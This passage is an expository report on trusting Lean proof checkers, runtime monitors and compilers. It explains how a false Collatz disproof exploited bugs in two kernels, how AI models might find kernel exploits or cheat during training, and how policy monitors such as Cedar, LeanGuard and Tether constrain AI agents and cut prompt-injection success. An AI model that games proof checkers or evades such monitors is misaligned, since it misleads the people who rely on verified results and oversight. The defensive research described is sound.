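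### Shared errors in today's checkers

The Arena's results make a similar test possible for proof checkers. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and together they made 29 such errors. If each checker's errors had fallen at random across the 97 tests, two separate programs would have accepted the same invalid proof in about 3.4 cases on average, but this happened in 23. This count excludes two pairs of checkers, each evidently two versions of one program.

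More than half of the 29 errors came from just five tests, all involving nested data types. Six checkers accepted the same proof from these tests. Nested types therefore look like the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

These numbers can't be used to estimate how often checkers fail on ordinary proofs. Many of the tests exist because someone found a bug, and some of the checkers are unfinished, including one that declined 59 of the 97 tests. But the numbers are a reason to doubt that 36 checkers provide 36 separate chances to catch a false proof.

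Some of the checkers also have common origins. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean derives directly from the official C++ kernel, probably shares some of its bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". Sonanoda, the offshoot of nanoda mentioned earlier, started as a copy of nanoda's code, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*. A checker called nanoclo accepts two invalid proofs. Its Fortran counterpart accepts the same two and four others, so changing the programming language fixed neither error.

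Even checkers with no common code may share a misunderstanding. N-version programming assumes a specification that everyone can consult, but Thomas complains in the wager that Lean's logic amounts in practice to "whatever the kernel accepts". A checker's author who is unsure how to treat an unusual case will often look at what the official kernel does and, if the kernel is wrong, may copy the error without copying any code.

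When the right answer is unclear, two checkers can disagree without either being at fault. The official kernel and nano-lean, the Arena's top-ranked checker, give opposite answers on 11 of the 30 corner cases. The Arena includes only corner cases that aren't known to affect soundness, so these disagreements don't demonstrate a bug. But they make a simple rule such as "investigate every disagreement" harder to follow.

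Lean's official kernel and nanoda also failed together on the projection bug described earlier, because both contained the same mistake. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which two supposedly separate components fail on the same input or for the same reason.

AI could greatly reduce the work of writing separate implementations, but different AI models may make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Shared errors are therefore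 a risk for projects like Philipp's, whose agents all came from one family of models.

Neither study tested proof checkers, and a multiple-choice question gives two models far fewer ways to be wrong than a long program does. The models tested are also well behind today's. A second family of models is therefore still worth having, but its errors may not be independent of the first's.

The Arena provides a little direct evidence. One of its checkers uses Vow, Paulo Matos's programming language for AI agents. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the program as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts". In November, however, the same version accepted two of the invalid proofs, and at least one other checker had also accepted each of them.

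### How one proof fooled two kernels

The most famous joint failure had two unrelated causes. When Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture appeared in July 2026, Paulson's blog Machine Logic reported that nanoda had "somehow" missed the error too. Lean's kernel had not checked one piece of the proof, and nanoda had checked that piece but wrongly accepted it.

According to Max in the wager, Kumar used the bug "cheekily" when launching a company that uses the verified prover Candle. The disproof was therefore a demonstration rather than a fraud, but a checker has to reject an invalid proof whatever the intent behind it.

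The attack declares a data type, E, and uses it inside another type, L, which also takes an argument b. L could be a list of E's with a label b that doesn't affect what the list contains. To handle the declaration, Lean's kernel replaces "L of E and b" with a new auxiliary type. Nothing inside L mentions b, so b doesn't appear in the auxiliary type. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, a kernel that checks only the auxiliary type never checks b.

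Kumar's proof put a nonsensical expression there, one that extracts a field from a value of type W as though the value belonged to an unrelated type, C. A kernel should reject this at once. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, adds that the exploit used two expressions engineered to have the same hash. The collision helped disguise the mismatch, and the resulting type confusion led to a proof of False.

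Nanoda did check b, but when it checked the extraction of a field, it did not verify the name of the type the field was supposed to come from. It therefore accepted the expression that Lean had never checked.

Lean4Lean also had the official kernel's gap, because Carneiro had ported its handling of these data types from that kernel. The three checkers had two different bugs among them, and a user who ran all three could not have counted on any of them to reject the proof.

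The dates, which matter for judging what went wrong, come from Brossard's advisory, the extracts from de Moura's postmortem at skybrian, and Lean FRO's release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 21 July | Bailey's nanoda gets a fix for the field-extraction bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported |
| 25 July | Kumar publishes the disproof; Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accept it |
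| 28 July | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a short proof of False and reports the Lean bug; de Moura's team has a fix an hour later and dates version 4.32.2 to the same day |
| 29 July | Lean's nightly test build includes the fix |
| 2 August | Brossard publishes a security advisory |

Brossard concluded that independent rechecking "was not sufficient" against this flaw. The advisory rated its severity at 7.1 out of 10 and noted that projects could inherit false results from a malicious software library. It wrongly stated that no stable release contained a fix. Brossard built a separate demonstration that proves 0 = 1 and ran it through leanchecker, which replays a proof through Lean's own kernel. Leanchecker accepted the proof too, as expected, since it uses the same kernel.

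De Moura drew a more favourable conclusion in his postmortem. He argued that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the attack needed two distinct bugs in two implementations, but that users need current versions of both. That is correct in this case, since anyone who had updated nanoda a few days earlier would have seen it reject the disproof.

But that protection depended heavily on good timing. If Chen had reported the nanoda bug two weeks later, the latest versions of both kernels would have accepted the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. If it had, the model got half of the attack from the public fix, and only users who were slow to update were exposed. If it had not, the model found flaws in two separate kernels by itself, which is more worrying. Breitner suggested a third explanation,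 that several people found such bugs at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

The postmortem's advice to keep both kernels current is sensible, but it can't protect users from a bug that nobody has reported. The projection bug later that summer could occur even with current versions of nanoda and Lean, because both programs had the wrong rule for the same case.

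### Why an attacker does not need luck

All the probabilities above apply to inputs chosen without regard to the checkers' faults, as an honest user's proofs roughly are. An attacker's success depends on whether any input fools every checker and how much work it takes to find one.

In the earlier example, two versions have a 1% chance of both failing on a given hard input. An attacker who tries 300 unrelated hard inputs has a 95% chance of finding one that fools both. With a third version, the attacker would need to try about 3,000 inputs for the same chance, which is still easy for a computer. Lean's leading checkers are public, so the attacker can run them privately and submit only a proof that has already passed. A company could keep one of its checkers secret, but then fewer people would test it.

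An attacker still can't combine just any two bugs, because every step of the proof must pass both checkers. If one invalid step passes only Lean and another passes only nanoda, a proof containing both steps fails, because nanoda rejects the first and Lean rejects the second.

The Collatz bug was unusually easy to combine with other bugs because Lean never examined b. The attacker could put anything there, including an expression that nanoda mishandled, so almost any error in how nanoda checked expressions could have completed the attack. The Lean FRO makes the same point in its release note, and advises anyone who handles malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well as Lean.

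With a bug like that, the attacker's work adds up instead of multiplying. If finding the Lean bug takes a week and finding a suitable nanoda bug takes another, the whole attack takes about two weeks, however rarely an ordinary proof would trigger either bug. Each further checker adds another search, unless it shares a flaw with one the attacker has already beaten. With the cache bug, by contrast, the attacker had to arrange exact hash values for one particular kernel, which left much less freedom to get the proof past a second.

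Training an AI model on Lean proofs can unintentionally become a search for kernel exploits. Requiring several kernels to agree makes an exploit harder to find, but it also rewards the model for any exploit that works on all of them. Max notes in the wager that it is unclear whether OpenAI found its Lean bugs by looking for them or whether some surfaced when models cheated in training.

Thomas, who works on Lean's tools, expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks people who look for cheats will expose them quickly. This confidence rests partly on checks that do a different job from a kernel's. For instance, a reviewer can print the malformed declaration in the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code and run it through Lean's front end, which the exploit had bypassed. The front end then reports an error.

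Such a check has the kind of diversity that Littlewood and Miller recommended, because something easy to hide from a kernel may be hard to hide from a program that prints and rereads the source. AI reviewers can provide another such check. Max says that everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could see that it cheated. But that proof made a sensational claim about a famous problem, so its reviewers had good reason to suspect it. A model could hide the same trick in millions of lines of code for a theorem that nobody doubts.

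Max and Thomas have a $256 bet, which Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but is flawed. At least two experienced Lean programmers must also examine the proof for 48 hours or more before anyone finds the flaw. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement of the result, and running more kernels would help only with the bug.

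## Watching the system while it runs

A runtime monitor compares measurements from the running system with a stated condition, such as a car's minimum distance to an obstacle. If the car gets too close, the monitor intervenes, whether the cause was a soundness bug in the verifier, a wrong assumption about the road or a broken machine. It can therefore catch the effects of brakes that have worn down since somebody modelled them, or of a faulty memory chip that has changed a number in a proved program. Extra kernels can't detect these faults because they only recheck the proof.

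Monitoring is also easier than verification, because a proof about a controller has to cover every command the controller could issue, while a monitor only has to check the next one. Engineers can therefore put a monitor around a component that nobody could verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. The pump has to be safe even though nobody can prove that the patient will press the button sensibly.

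Philipp reasoned similarly when he checked each of Z3's answers instead of proving Z3 correct. But when a checker rejects a certificate, the user only goes without a result, whereas a moving car still needs a command after the monitor rejects one.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha set out the best-known solution, the *Simplex architecture*, in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Simplex as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Engineers call the wider family of designs *runtime assurance*.

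Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose somebody has proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast one. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then reads through the result once to check the order. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, whatever the fast program does.

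Steering commands are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a particular command is the right one. Simplex needs to establish only that the system could still recover afterwards:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out the worst state the system could reach before the next check.
3. If the fallback controller could keep the system safe from that state, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one.
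4. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years by 2008. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

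The design works only if faults in the complex software can't corrupt the monitor or the fallback controller. Carneiro ran a proof checker as a separate process for the same reason. The fallback controller must also run on time and work correctly despite whatever has gone wrong elsewhere.

### When a car may still accelerate

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², its main controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds. The fallback controller brakes as hard as it can.

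Stopping from speed v at a constant deceleration b takes v²/(2b) metres, so the car needs 400/10 = 40 metres if it brakes immediately. Before letting it accelerate, the monitor also has to allow for the time until the next check:

1. In 0.1 seconds, the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres.
2. Its speed rises to 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s.
3. Braking from that speed takes 20.2²/10 = 40.804 metres.

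The total is 42.814 metres, or about 42.8. In general, if A is the maximum acceleration and ε is the time between checks, the car may accelerate only if the distance d satisfies

d ≥ vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b).

Suppose the obstacle is 42.814 metres away and the car accelerates. At the next check it is 40.804 metres away. Accelerating again would require about 43.6 metres, so the fallback controller brakes and the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle. A simpler monitor might compare the distance only with the car's current stopping distance, which is 40 metres before it accelerates. It would allow acceleration at 41 metres, and 0.1 seconds later the car would have 38.99 metres left but need 40.8 to stop.

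Less frequent checks are expensive. If the monitor checked only once a second, the limit would rise to 69.4 metres.

Now suppose the brakes can manage only 4 m/s². The safe limit is then 53.0 metres, but the monitor still uses 42.8. A car that accelerates at that distance and then brakes as hard as it can will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s, or 33 km/h. The monitor's arithmetic is correct and the switch happens when it should, but the fallback controller can't brake as hard as the 42.8-metre limit requires.

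### From a proved model to machine code

Somebody has to show that a condition like the one above really does keep the car safe, through any number of checks. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed ModelPlex to derive monitors from a model that engineers have already proved safe. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) writes the result of that first proof as

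A → [α\*]S.

Here α is one cycle of the model, in which the controller chooses a command and then the car moves. The star means the cycle can repeat any number of times. The formula means that if the assumptions A hold at the start, the safety condition S holds after every possible run.

ModelPlex then has to decide whether the real car is behaving like the model. For the controller, this means asking whether the model's controller could have issued the command that the real one has just proposed. Suppose the model allows braking at 5 m/s² at any time, and any acceleration from −5 to 2 m/s² if the obstacle is far enough away. ModelPlex applies proof rules that remove the program from the question and leave only arithmetic. A choice between two branches becomes "or", a test becomes "and", and an assignment becomes a substitution. For a proposed acceleration a, the result is

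a = −5, or (−5 ≤ a ≤ 2 and d ≥ 0.1v + 0.01 + (v + 0.2)²/10).

This is the condition from the example, but now with a proof that the system is safe if the monitoring formula holds for the current measurements and the chosen command.

ModelPlex can also derive a monitor for the physics. After 0.1 seconds of full braking from 20.2 m/s, the car should be travelling at 19.7 m/s. With the weaker brakes it would be at 19.8 m/s, so the monitor would detect the fault at the first check after braking began. By then the car would have about ten metres too little room to stop. Engineers would have to test the brakes earlier, while the car still had enough room, or assume weaker brakes from the start.

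Real sensors also have errors, so measurements never match a model exactly. The 2018 work extends ModelPlex to sensors and actuators with limited errors. If the distance reading could be wrong by up to a metre in either direction, the car in the example would need a reading of at least 43.8 metres before accelerating.

Rounding introduces another kind of error. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex's formulas use exact real numbers, which a controller's processor can't store. A program that rounded 42.814 to 42.81 would let the car accelerate four millimetres too close. Bohrer and colleagues built VeriPhy in 2018 to solve this problem. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for each quantity and accepts a command only if the formula is certain to hold within those bounds. CakeML's verified compiler then preserves this guarantee in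 the machine code.

The guarantee still depends on the sensors staying within their stated error bounds and on the car's motion matching the model's physics. A physics monitor can detect some violations of these assumptions, but it relies on the same sensors.

### Checking the monitor

The monitor is itself a program, so it needs checking too. The car's monitor evaluates one short formula, but other monitors have to search a long history of events. For example, a rule might require every payment over $10,000 to have a manager's approval from the preceding seven days. The monitor has to match each payment with the right approval and decide whether an approval exactly seven days old still counts. It also has to discard old events, or it will eventually run out of memory.

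Engineers can write such rules in *metric first-order temporal logic*, which combines statements about data with time limits. Joshua Schneider, David Basin, Srđan Krstić and Dmitriy Traytel built VeriMon, a monitor for this logic, and described it in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019). They proved its algorithm correct in Isabelle/HOL and used Isabelle to generate the program. They then ran it on the same inputs as two unverified monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu, and found cases in which the outputs differed. A verified monitor is useful for testing other monitors even if it is too slow to deploy, because its output indicates which program is wrong.

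VeriMon's users still have to trust Isabelle's kernel and code generator. The compiler in *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (2020) requires trust in different tools. It translates rules in the monitoring language Lola into Rust code and adds annotations that the verifier Viper can use to prove the code correct. Viper relies on Z3, one of the solvers in which Philipp found soundness bugs.

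### What a monitor can enforce

Suppose a monitor sees only what a program has done so far and can intervene only by halting it. Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so irreparably by some definite point. "Never make a payment without approval" is a safety property because once the program makes an unapproved payment, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

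The monitor has to judge each run by what has happened so far, without knowing how it will continue. It lets an endless run proceed only if every finite beginning of that run is acceptable. The runs it allows are therefore exactly those that never reach a forbidden beginning, which is what a safety property describes.

"Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property. An answer might still come however long a request has waited, so there is never a point when halting the program is justified. A ten-second deadline creates such a point, but halting the program then doesn't produce an answer.

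Simplex can do more than halt, because the fallback controller issues commands. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed in 2005 that monitors able to suppress or insert actions can enforce properties that a halting monitor can't. In practice, someone first has to find a simple action that helps. Braking is such an action for a car, but no simple program can correctly answer whatever question a customer asks.

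A monitor is also limited because it observes only one run, while some security properties depend on how different runs compare (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026, *Tether*). Suppose one program always prints 0 and another prints the last binary digit of a secret number. If that digit is 0, both programs print 0, but only the second has leaked part of the secret.

A monitor's verdict also depends on accurate measurements. If a sensor stops responding, the monitor can treat the missing reading as a violation and brake. If the sensor works but fails to detect an obstacle, the monitor receives an ordinary reading of an empty road.

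### Cedar and its Lean model

Monitors have a new use in AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. If an agent issues refunds for an online shop, its developers can put a refund limit in the model's prompt, but the model might exceed it anyway. A monitor outside the model can check each tool call before it takes effect.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced such a monitor in late 2025 and fully released it on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). The monitor uses Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that permits bulk discounts only for platinum customers who order at least 50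 items, excluding limited editions. The customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the quantity in its call, so the rule has to constrain it.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS gained confidence in the engine that applies these rules. The team wrote a simple 1,673-line version in Lean and proved several facts about it, such as that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule and that the order of the rules never matters. The engine AWS actually runs is a separate 15,693-line Rust program, which has no such proof. To check it against the Lean version, the team generates millions of random rules and requests every day and compares the two programs' answers. This takes much less work than a full proof like Keel's, but it can miss bugs.

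Working on the Lean model and its proofs exposed four bugs, including one that could make Cedar's rule validator run forever. Random testing found another 21, ten of them by comparing the Rust code with the Lean model. In one of those ten cases, the bug was in the Lean model, which rejected a valid internet address. Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. One was in the operation that decides whether a user belongs to a group, and it could have directly caused a wrong access decision.

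If a rule fails while Cedar is evaluating it, perhaps because it mentions a misspelled field, Cedar ignores that rule and uses the others. Ignoring a permit rule is cautious, but ignoring a forbid rule removes the prohibition. The validator is meant to reject such rules in advance. Proving that it does so is the hardest part of the Lean work, and the validator accounts for about four-fifths of the proof code.

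Cedar's simplicity also lets AWS analyse the rules. A tool translates them into a formula and uses an SMT solver to check, for example, whether the new rules allow any request that the old ones would deny. In one example from AWS, an edit adds a condition to an exception. The exception then applies less often, so an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rules would have blocked becomes eligible for a discount, even though the edit looks stricter.

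### Rules about earlier actions

Cedar judges each request separately, so it can cap a single transfer but not a running total. In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions. Dogwood uses part of the logic that VeriMon monitors.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a rule that is meant to limit an agent to $5,000 in total transfers but counts only completed ones. If the agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once, none has completed when the monitor checks the others, so it allows all three. This rule would let the $6,000 through even if every component were free of bugs. Adding up requests instead of completions fixes the problem and changes only one word of the rule.

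Rules about history also have drawbacks. AWS's analysis tools don't work on them, so nobody can use a solver to check whether an edit has loosened one. The monitor also has to keep a trustworthy record of events. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule in AWS's service can only use events from the same session and the last 24 hours. A spending limit therefore applies to each session separately, and a company that wants a limit per customer has to enforce it somewhere else.

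InfoQ reports that AWS also plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. An engine that can only allow or deny calls can't make an agent do anything, so it could at most report that a required action hasn't happened yet.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, which records how messages, tool calls and results depend on one another and checks each proposed action against rules written in Datalog. Datalog is restricted enough that the engine always returns a verdict.

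### Actions that cannot be undone

A monitor that examines an action afterwards may be too late, because nobody can recall an email or a confidential file from somebody else's server. But examining a command before it runs may not be enough, because its text often doesn't reveal its effects. For example, an agent might run a long Python script, and only running the script shows which files it will open.

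Sistla and colleagues handle this by letting the command run without letting its effects out. Their system, Tether, works as follows:

1. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system, so the real files don't change.
2. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back any network traffic.
3. It translates these records into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload".
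4. A monitor written in Lean checks the actions against the rules.
5. If the rules allow everything so far, Tether makes the changes permanent and sends the traffic. Otherwise it discards them.

The monitor also tracks where sensitive data has gone. For example, it lets an agent upload a public status report but denies the same upload command if the agent has copied a confidential inventory into the report.

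Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that the 24 rules in their test policy guarantee seven broader properties, including that secret data never reaches an outside host. The proofs are about the simple actions and don't cover step 3, the translation from the operating system's records. Users have to trust that translation, much as Verus users have to trust the translation from Rust to AIR. The trusted base also includes the operating system, the network proxy and Lean's compiler.

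Operating-system records don't show exactly which data ended up where, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes the second contains data from the first. This makes leaks harder to miss but causes false alarms. On ordinary engineering work, Tether wrongly blocked 5 of 218 runs in one benchmark (2.3%) and 69 of 1,372 in another (5.0%). Seventeen of these 74 false alarms occurred because an agent had searched a whole disk, opening secret files along the way. Most of the others involved unrequested changes to protected files, which Sistla and colleagues argue Tether was right to flag.

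Even a rate this low can be a nuisance. If one run in 10,000 were dangerous and the monitor caught it, users would see roughly 465 false alarms for each genuine one. The rate could also be higher elsewhere, because the team refined its rules using runs from the same benchmarks and left out runs that Tether couldn't fully trace. In a car, a false alarm can be dangerous, since the fallback controller might brake hard when the motorway ahead is clear and other cars are close behind.

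### What enforcement costs

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) went further than AWS by proving that the program that makes the decisions is correct. LeanGuard checks each tool call against the live database and a history of earlier events. The proof, written in Lean, shows that LeanGuard allows a call only if the call satisfies a separate mathematical definition of the rules. If information is missing or malformed, the program denies the call, whereas Cedar would ignore the affected rule.

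In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), Millstone, Akidau and colleagues tested a Cedar-based monitor that can also remove protected information before it reaches the agent. They work at Redpanda, which sells such a system. They ran 3,621 trials on imitations of two common business tools and counted a failure whenever protected data reached the agent, a protected value appeared in the agent's answer, or a forbidden change went through.

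| Test | Unwanted outcome | Rate without and with the monitor | Tasks completed without and with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues, customer service | run in which an AI judge found a broken rule | 9.7% → 6.5% | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues, read-only access | successful direct attack on the agent | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| Millstone and colleagues, business tools | protected data exposed or forbidden change made | 57.6% → 0.2% | 79.1% → 60.9% |

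In the customer-service test, agents without LeanGuard carried out at least 33 calls that its rules forbid, and agents with it carried out none. The proof predicts this result, because the test counted violations of the same rules that LeanGuard enforces. The violations flagged by the AI judge are a more independent measure, and they fell by only about a third. Some of the remaining cases were the judge's mistakes. Others involved requirements that nobody had translated into Lean, or an incorrect confirmation from the simulated customer.

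The read-only test shows how much the choice of rules matters. LeanGuard blocked every task that needed to change a record, which accounts for most of the lost work. In the telecom part of the test, where ordinary tasks rarely needed changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75% while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. LeanGuard also checks only tool calls. When the harm was in what the agent wrote to the customer, attacks in customer service and travel still succeeded in 30.2% of runs, compared with 41.0% without LeanGuard.

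Millstone and colleagues' figures look better when work that leaked something doesn't count as a success. The share of tasks that agents completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 percentage points. In four answers, however, the monitor removed a protected value but couldn't stop an agent from inferring it from the information that remained.

Explaining a refusal can recover some of the lost work. When LeanGuard's refusals included the rule that had blocked the action, agents later met the requirement and completed 9.1% of the blocked actions, compared with 5.5% when the refusals gave no explanation. Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for a small change that would make a blocked call acceptable. For 88 of the 252 calls blocked because of a wrong value, Lean found a change and proved it acceptable, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund back to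 the original payment method. The team ran this search only on recorded calls, so how much it would help a working agent is not yet clear.

A high blocking rate can also be misleading. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) used language models to translate an 88-rule policy for medical-record agents into Cedar. Earlier researchers had written guardrails by hand for only 23 of those rules. In one set of 300 recorded runs on ordinary tasks, 86 included an attempt to change a record, and the new rules blocked 85 of them. The paper presents this as evidence of better coverage, but a rule that forbade every change would have blocked all 86.

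Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how many of the blocked tasks an agent could have completed properly. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before making a change. A live agent might have complied after the first refusal, but a recorded one couldn't respond to it. They acknowledge that developers who find the rules too restrictive may switch the protection off entirely.

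## Compilers, runtimes and hardware beneath the proof

Monitors and proof checkers run as machine code, but most of the proofs described so far are about source code. Candle's proof extends to machine code, while Keel's stops at the C program. A checker verified only at the source level still depends on the compiler that translates it, the *runtime* that handles memory and files while it runs, and the processor. A fault in any of these could make the checker accept a false certificate even if its source code is correct.

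### Thompson's compiler attack

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how a compiler can add a back door to a program without leaving a trace in any source code. He had built such a compiler.

The attack works because people often write a compiler in its own language and use the old version to compile the new one. Thompson first gives a harmless example, in which a programmer wants a C compiler to treat "\v" as a vertical tab, character number 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognize "\v", so the programmer writes the number 11 in the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The new compiler recognizes "\v", so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". From then on, each compiler inserts the number into the next version it compiles, although the source no longer contains it.

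Thompson passed on something worse in the same way:

1. He added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password he had chosen.
2. He added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this source and installed the result.
4. He deleted both additions from the source.

Anyone who compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another sabotaged compiler. Reading the source does not reveal the sabotage, because the malicious code now exists only in machine code. Thompson noted that the same attack could be hidden in an assembler or in a processor's *microcode*, its built-in low-level instructions, where it would be harder to catch.

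A proof about a checker's source code can't reveal this attack either. A sabotaged compiler could recognise the checker and make it accept any certificate containing a secret mark, and every theorem about the source would still be true.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), turned a short suggestion by Henry Spencer into a test for such sabotage. Suppose A is the suspect compiler and T is a different compiler that can also compile A's source code. The test has four steps:

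1. Compile A's source with A and confirm that the result is identical to A.
2. Compile A's source with T to get a new compiler, B. Its machine code will probably look quite different from A's, but it should do the same job.
3. Compile A's source with B to get C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A was faithfully compiled from its source, A and B both behave as that source specifies, so they produce identical output from the same input, and C matches A. If A contains hidden code that it copies into its successors, C lacks that code and differs from A.

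T must translate A's source correctly and contain no sabotage that affects this test, but it can be slow or even malicious in other ways. A must also produce the same output whenever it compiles the same input. The tester can choose or write T after the attack, so the attacker can't easily know which second compiler to sabotage. A match shows that the source code accurately describes A, but people still have to read that source to find out whether it is harmless.

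In *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022), Courant, Lepiller and Scherer applied the test to version 4.07 of the compiler for OCaml, the language in which HOL Light and Rocq are written. They had no second OCaml compiler, so they wrote a slow substitute in under two person-months. It consists of an interpreter for most of OCaml, written in a small subset of the language, and a compiler for that subset, written in Scheme. The OCaml compiler runs 27,500 times slower this way than usual, but the whole process takes less than four hours. The result matched the official compiler bit for bit.

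That is good evidence about one version of one compiler, but the test still relied on other software, including a Scheme system and the C code that runs OCaml programs. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows why such tools matter. It describes an attack on NixOS, a version of Linux, through strip, a tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs. The build process runs strip on almost every program, including each new copy of strip, so a sabotaged copy can infect its own replacement. In the demonstration, it infected 3,790 of 3,791 programs, all except Firefox, whose build skips strip. No build or functional test failed.

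Changing the compiler doesn't help if the same sabotaged `strip` program processes both results, because both will contain the same hidden code. *Reproducible builds*, in which different people compile the same source and compare the files, fail for the same reason if everyone starts with the same sabotaged tools. Wheeler's proof still holds, because it assumes that every program used in the test is free of sabotage that could affect the result. But the attack makes that assumption much harder to meet than finding a second compiler would be.

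### Building everything from 357 bytes

Another approach is to get rid of the old tools. In 2023, GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced a collection of more than 22,000 software packages that starts from a 357-byte program called hex0. Hex0 converts pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes and ignores comments. Its source is therefore a list of its own bytes with comments explaining them, and a patient person can check the program against its source by hand.

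The Guix developers use hex0 to build a slightly more capable program, and that program to build another. After several steps they have a small C compiler, which builds an interpreter and compiler called Mes. Mes compiles TinyCC, which compiles an old version of the GNU compiler GCC, which is then used to build a newer one. The old version is necessary because building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013.

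This leaves much less machine code that nobody can check, but much more source code to read. Mes alone has about 5,000 lines of C. The build still used a 25-megabyte program to control the first steps and ran on an existing Linux kernel. Mes is also well suited to Wheeler's test, so the two methods work well together. Its developers got identical copies on three Linux distributions, although Wheeler points out that all three used versions of GCC and shared many other components.

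The effort all this deserves depends on the threat. Courant and colleagues did not know whether anyone had ever used Thompson's attack in practice, though they had heard of two accidental bugs that survived from one compiler to the next. Attackers have simpler options. In 2015, according to Wheeler, a tampered copy of Apple's development tools added malicious code to an estimated 4,000 or more apps, and it did not have to reproduce itself to do so.

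### CompCert's record

A compiler that nobody has tampered with can still have bugs. Xavier Leroy's CompCert, a C compiler written mostly in Coq, comes with a proof that when it successfully compiles a program with no undefined behavior, the assembly code behaves as the source prescribes.

In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for differences in the output. They found bugs in all 11 compilers and reported 325 in total.

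Six of the bugs in CompCert made it silently produce wrong code. One affected a test of whether −1 is at most "1 and x", which is always 0 or 1. The test should be true, but CompCert treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into a very large number, so the test evaluated to false. All six bugs were in an unverified part of the front end, and Leroy later extended the proof to cover more of it. Two other bugs produced a number too large for a processor instruction, which the assembler rejected.

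The Csmith team found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified optimisations after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence, because they had designed Csmith to test that part of a compiler and had found bugs there in every other compiler they tested. They also never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, in contrast to Knight and Leveson's missile programs. They suggested that most compiler bugs occur in code that works on an internal form of the program, and that these forms differ greatly between compilers.

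*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines everything outside the proof that could make CompCert produce wrong code.

| What users trust | Faults that Monniaux and Boulmé report |
|---|---|
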